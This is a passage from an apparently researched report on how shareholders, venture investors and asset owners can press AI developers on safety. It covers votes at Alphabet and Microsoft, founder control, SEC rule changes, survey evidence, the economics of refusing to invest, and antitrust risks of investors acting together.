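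There is little sign that the votes changed much inside the companies. Alphabet set up a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, and its board cited the committee when it opposed the proposal on AI oversight. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats this proposal as the only one of the ten that arguably influenced the company. Even that is uncertain, because Alphabet may have wanted the committee anyway, and the committee met only once in 2025.

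In June 2026, after the 2025 vote, Microsoft published a summary of a review that found the Israeli military had stored mass surveillance data on the company's cloud. Press reports had prompted the review, so it can't be credited to the vote. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement supporting the human rights proposal, complains that the summary omits the method and any mention of remedies. The proposal is on the ballot again for Microsoft's meeting on 8 December, and its filers hold more than $300 million of shares, up from $80 million.

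Shareholders can also vote against a director, which is more personal than asking for a report. Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) compares two pension funds' policies on these votes. San Francisco's public employees' fund may oppose the directors responsible for AI, but generally only after poor oversight has caused material harm to shareholders. Railpen, which runs British railway workers' pensions, will consider doing so when there is "egregious social impact" and weak governance. Railpen could therefore vote against a director over an AI accident that hurt the public but not shareholders, while the San Francisco fund generally would not. Both funds would normally act only after something had gone wrong.

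### When founders hold most of the votes

Published results can understate outside investors' support for a proposal. Suppose a founder holds 60% of the votes and opposes a proposal that gets 18%. All of that support came from the other 40%, so 45% of the outside vote (18/40) was in favour. Even if every outsider had supported the proposal, it would have lost by 60 to 40.

At Alphabet, for example, Class B shares carry ten votes each, and insiders hold almost all of them. They are 6.9% of all shares but have 58.9% of the votes. Because some other shareholders didn't vote, Class B shares made up about 68% of the votes counted on shareholder proposals. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates the outside vote by assuming that all Class B votes were cast with the board. On that assumption, 96% of the outside vote supported a proposal to give every share one vote, which failed with 31% overall.

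The AI proposals do better on this measure but still lose. Support for the report on AI data rises from 12.2% to an estimated 37.6%, and support for the one on misinformation from 9.3% to 28.6%. Founder control therefore did not decide these votes, since most outside shareholders also opposed the proposals. It also cannot explain the defeats at Microsoft, which has no special class of founder shares.

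Majority Action counted 18 shareholder proposals on AI that went to a vote across the market in 2025. Eight got more than 20% of the independent vote, and five got more than 30%. At Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armed forces and police, 56% of non-insider investors backed a human rights assessment, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice.

Anthropic's public shareholders have less than 49.9% of the votes on general matters, so they could not pass a safety proposal that the co-founders opposed. The trust also controls most board seats, which limits what public shareholders could achieve by voting against directors.

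### Changes to the US rules

Shareholders may soon find it harder to get a proposal onto the ballot. A US rule, Rule 14a-8, sets out when a listed company must include a shareholder's proposal in the documents it sends before a meeting. A company that wanted to leave one out would normally ask the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, whether they objected.

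In November 2025 the staff stopped answering most of these requests. They still answered requests about whether a proposal was a proper subject for shareholders under state law until August 2026, according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2026). Companies must still notify the SEC and the shareholder when they plan to exclude a proposal, according to Debevoise's *SEC Ends Rule 14a-8 No-Action Review Process* (2026).

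The change may have affected Amazon's ballot. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve shareholder proposals, counting all subjects. The SEC staff agreed with it on five, shareholders withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026, without the staff's review, Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. Not all companies have taken advantage of the change. Alphabet filed only one exclusion notice in 2026, and Meta filed none.

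A shareholder who disagrees with a company's exclusion of a proposal can sue. Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026) reports five such lawsuits in a single month, compared with fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years. But a lawsuit costs far more than a letter to the regulator, which matters to the small religious and charitable funds that file many of these proposals.

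On 16 September 2026 the SEC went further and proposed abolishing the rule, which it considers beyond its legal powers (*Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)*, 2026). State law and each company's governing documents would then determine which proposals the company has to include. A week later, Holloway (2026) reported in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* that Microsoft had agreed to keep the existing rights through 2027. If the SEC abolishes the rule, shareholders in a newly listed developer such as Anthropic could need a similar agreement, or a favourable state law, to put a question about safety to a vote.

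## How many investors do this, and whether competition defeats it

Nobody has counted how many investors check an AI company's safety before they invest. The evidence consists of one review of public documents and a few small surveys, nearly all of them about responsible AI.

### What investors believe and what they do

Amnesty International and Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Silicon Shadows* (2023) looked at ten of the largest venture firms investing in generative AI and two start-up accelerators, all in the United States. The researchers read the firms' websites, then wrote to all twelve in May 2023 and again in November. None replied, so the review may have missed checks that firms carry out but don't publish. It also ended around the time RIL launched its commitments, so it can't show whether the commitments changed anything.

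Surveys can reveal practices that investors don't publish, but the results depend heavily on who answers. Fehlinger describes a survey of 56 venture investors that Reframe Venture and its partners ran between September 2025 and February 2026. Reframe Venture had put an open link in its newsletter and hoped for 100 replies. People who read a newsletter about responsible investing are probably more interested in the subject than the average venture investor.

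The same partners had earlier interviewed 26 large institutional asset owners managing more than $1.5 trillion, according to the World Economic Forum's *Responsible investing is still important to institutional asset owners. Here's why* (2025). Fehlinger (2025) reported the survey results in *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI*. One result is 75%, which no whole number out of 26 gives, so some of the institutions may have skipped the survey questions. The published percentages would all fit 16 replies.

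The table also draws on *VCs agree responsible AI is good business* (an ImpactAlpha article by Reframe's research lead) and UK Private Capital's *Field Notes from SuperReturn Venture* (2026).

| Group | Stated belief or commitment | Reported practice or ability |
|---|---|---|
| 12 large US venture firms and accelerators, 2023 | 3 publicly commit to considering responsible technology | 1 says it does human rights due diligence; 1 helps portfolio companies with responsible technology |
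| 56 venture investors, 2025–26 | 73% think stronger responsible AI practices make a company more likely to succeed financially | Fewer than half include responsible AI in due diligence; 14% rate their firm's AI risk assessment as good; 27% say they have enough expertise |
| Large asset owners, published 2025 | 75% see a significant long-term investment risk in ignoring the harms of data and AI; 88% would like due diligence questions for venture funds | 19% say they have enough expertise |

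The 73% is probably too high for the industry as a whole, because investors interested in the topic were more likely to fill in the survey. The low figures in the last column are more informative, since even among these investors, only about eight people thought their firm was good at assessing AI risk.

Large Asian funds report much more activity. Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, commissioned a survey of 100 fund managers with at least $1 billion each. Of those focused on technology, 91% said they had a responsible technology policy. But a fund can have a policy just by publishing one on its website, and the respondents included private equity managers, who often control the companies they own.

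The same survey, ION Analytics' *Asia Funds ESG + Sustainability Survey 2025* (2025), found that 49% of managers had rejected an investment over environmental, social and governance (ESG) concerns, up from 23% in 2023. Those concerns could have been about pollution or working conditions as easily as AI.

### How many investors would have to refuse

An investor who walks away may change nothing, because the company can take someone else's money. Suppose a company wants to raise an amount S and investors offer k times as much. If the investors who refuse hold a share r of those offers, (1 − r)kS is left. The company falls short only if that is less than S, which means:

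r > 1 − 1/k

If investors offer a company twice the money it wants, those offering more than half of that money would have to refuse to leave it short. If they offer four times what it wants, the share rises to more than 75%.

In January 2026 Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, announced that it had raised $20 billion against a target of $15 billion. xAI would have missed its target only if investors providing more than $5 billion of that, or 25%, had refused to invest. The figure could be higher, because xAI may have turned money away. Shortly before the announcement, xAI's chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of women and children, and regulators in several countries were asking questions. Most of the investors had presumably agreed to invest before this, so the round doesn't show whether the scandal would have put them off.

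The surveys suggest that there are too few refusers to stop a popular round. If fewer than half of a fairly keen group ask about responsible AI at all, even fewer would reject a popular company over a bad answer. However, the formula depends on the share of dollars rather than the share of investors, and dollars are much more concentrated. Five firms raised 73.1% of new US venture fund commitments in the first quarter of 2026, according to the *Q1 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026). A few large firms could therefore make a difference, provided that sovereign funds and technology companies didn't supply the money instead.

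Refusals can also lower the share price without stopping the funding round. Suppose a company wants to raise $10 billion, and losing some bidders lowers its pre-investment valuation from $90 billion to $80 billion. It then has to sell 11.1% of the company instead of 10%. Founders who expect a safety delay to cost them more than the extra shares would probably accept the lower price and skip the delay.

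The formula assumes that k is above 1, but OpenAI's recent trouble raising money shows that even a leading developer can't always count on that. When offers fall short of the target, one large investor has much more bargaining power, which it can use to push for safety if it wants to.

### Competition for founders

Venture firms also worry that asking will lose them the deal. PRI, which interviewed venture investors and asset owners for a 2022 paper, found that successful firms compete for the best founders but don't need to compete for backers. Many believed that making few governance demands helped them win deals. Some also fear that extra checks would slow them down in a competitive deal, according to *Engaging Venture Capital GPs on ESG* (2023), a guide from ILPA, an association of limited partners.

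Asset owners have a similar problem with the funds. Pandian and Dunbar, who both worked at PRI, heard that some asset owners were afraid to raise commercial or ESG issues in case the manager shut them out of a fund. This was anecdotal, but it fits PRI's finding that managers sometimes saw backers who asked about such issues as difficult.

Some venture investors reject the idea. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, responded to RIL's 2023 pledge with "Absolutely not", according to Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future*. The Information reported that RIL's founder, Hemant Taneja, had drawn "a loud chorus of jeers" from other venture investors for arguing that profit must come with purpose. A founder who dislikes safety questions can therefore find a large firm that agrees. Axios says investors also use these positions to market themselves to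 founders, so a firm known for caution might attract cautious founders.

The clearest case of investors influencing who runs a frontier developer did not involve a demand for more safety. On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid. Investors had no vote on the dismissal, but Axios reported that several were central to the effort to bring him back. One of them, Vinod Khosla, promised to back Altman in whatever he did next. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor and its supplier of computing power, offered jobs to Altman and the staff.

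Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board, and Microsoft gained an observer's seat. The investors' influence is hard to separate from the employees', and the board never said it had dismissed Altman over safety. But the episode suggests that investors can have a lot of power without formal rights, at least when they can offer a company's staff other jobs.

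### Selling and voting in listed companies

Selling shares in a listed company has an even weaker effect than refusing to invest in a private round. When some investors sell for ethical reasons, others must hold more of the company's shares, and they want a slightly higher return for doing so. This raises the company's cost of capital, the return it has to offer investors. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, the finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated the increase at less than 0.005 percentage points. They calculated that ethical investors would need to hold more than 80% of all investable wealth to change the cost of capital by more than 1%.

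These figures are for companies that fail ESG screens in general. The effect grows with the targeted companies' share of the market, so it would be larger for a boycott of the big AI companies. It also grows with the share of investors who join in, and there is little sign that many would sell because of concerns about frontier safety.

Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared selling shares with voting in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). In their model, voting produces the best result for society if most investors care even slightly about harm to others. A little concern is enough to make a small shareholder vote for a safer policy, because they bear only a tiny part of its cost if it passes, while the benefit goes to everyone. Selling doesn't produce this result unless everyone cares a lot. If most investors are purely selfish, selling works better than voting but still generally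 falls short of the best result.

The argument for voting doesn't apply at several AI companies, because founders control the votes and other shareholders can't decide the outcome. Fund managers also cast many of the votes on behalf of the people whose money they invest, and may not share those people's views. BlackRock, the largest of these managers, supported over 40% of environmental and social proposals in 2021 and under 2% in 2025, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026).

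### When a company can't simply find another investor

The refusal formula assumes that all money is interchangeable, but some investors bring things that others can't. A frontier developer can replace a venture fund's $100 million much more easily than a cloud company's data centres. A supplier of computing power could in principle make safety tests a condition of access, but it earns more when the developer trains and runs larger models, so it has a reason not to slow the developer down. A specialist investor whose advice founders value might be able to ask more questions without losing the deal, though its bargaining power will be limited if founders can get similar advice elsewhere.

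Customers can be harder to replace than investors. ImpactAlpha's article reports that large companies increasingly want secure systems and clear data handling before they buy. If the hospital triage start-up can't show its test results, it may find another investor but still lose the hospital as a customer.

Insurers could have a similar effect. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some US insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies. If regulators agree, a start-up that needs cover might have to show an insurer its tests. Both kinds of pressure work best for products in ordinary use, because a hospital, for example, has less reason to ask what an unreleased model did during a hacking test.

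Law can remove the disadvantage strict investors face. If every developer must run a certain test, no founder can avoid it by choosing a different fund. Law helps less when its requirements are unclear. In the Reframe survey, investors complained more about not knowing what regulators would require than about the cost of complying, and that uncertainty made it harder for firms to commit money and staff.

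### Asset owners acting together

If many asset owners asked their fund managers the same questions, managers would find it harder to avoid those questions by choosing other backers. The World Economic Forum article gives an example from ESG reporting, where an industry body, a responsible-investment network and seven large European state investors agreed on a common template. American managers who raise money in Europe also have to meet European investors' standards. This example shows that joint requests can change what funds report, which is easier than changing what they refuse to finance.

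Asset owners may have more bargaining power than they use. At Reframe Venture's Stanford summit, participants argued that a weak market for raising venture funds lets asset owners ask for more. About half of the venture investors in the 2026 survey expected responsible AI to come up the next time they raised money. But asking about it won't help much if asset owners can't judge the answers. ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs* reports that they tend to rely on their fund managers' expertise but admit they can't properly evaluate those managers.

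Many asset owners also want more AI in their portfolios. PitchBook's *LP Co-Investments in US VC* (2026) finds that the fast-rising value of AI companies is a major reason asset owners seek direct stakes alongside their funds. Managers have an incentive to offer these stakes to attract backers, so both sides have some bargaining power. With five firms raising almost three-quarters of new money, asset owners probably have the most influence over smaller managers, who are less likely to lead a frontier developer's funding round.

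Joint action also carries a legal risk in the United States. In November 2024, eleven states led by Texas sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, three large asset managers. The states, later thirteen, alleged that the managers had used their shares in competing coal companies to reduce output, which raised prices. In August 2025 a federal court let most of the case proceed (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, 2025). According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, the judge found that the managers' joining the same climate groups at around the same time could help to show an agreement between them. He had to take the states' allegations as true at that stage, so he did not decide whether the managers broke the law.

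Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million and denied doing anything unlawful. It agreed to leave the PRI and, for five years, not to pressure companies by selling their shares or threatening to. BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the case. In May they were asking the judge to narrow the claims, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*. The two sides have until 2027 to gather evidence, according to Columbia Law School's *Climate Skeptics Rush to Misuse Texas v. BlackRock* (2025).

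AI investors could face a similar claim, especially if they own shares in several rival developers. An agreement to refuse money to any developer that won't delay risky models would be the most vulnerable to such a claim, because it could reduce what the developers sell. Asking questions is safer. According to Columbia Law School, the federal antitrust agencies supported the states but indicated that investors can often discuss oversight with a company or press for better reporting without losing their legal protection as passive investors. Asset owners could therefore probably share a list of safety questions, as long as each decided for itself what to do with the answers.

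### The slowdowns of 2026

There seems to be no public example of a developer delaying or withholding a frontier model because an investor demanded it. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business all called for slower AI development. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that these calls followed an Anthropic researcher's resignation and public warning, and doesn't mention any pressure from investors.

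Anthropic also promised to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI said it would do the same. This is close to the outside verification that some investors want, but Huamani and Chan attribute the idea to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

OpenAI said at the time that it would not list its shares in 2026 while it continued its safety work. It is unclear what investors thought of this. Their later reluctance to join its private funding round may simply have been about the price.

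On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. There is no clear evidence of how investors reacted either. Anthropic had only just listed, so even a sharp move in its share price would have been hard to interpret.
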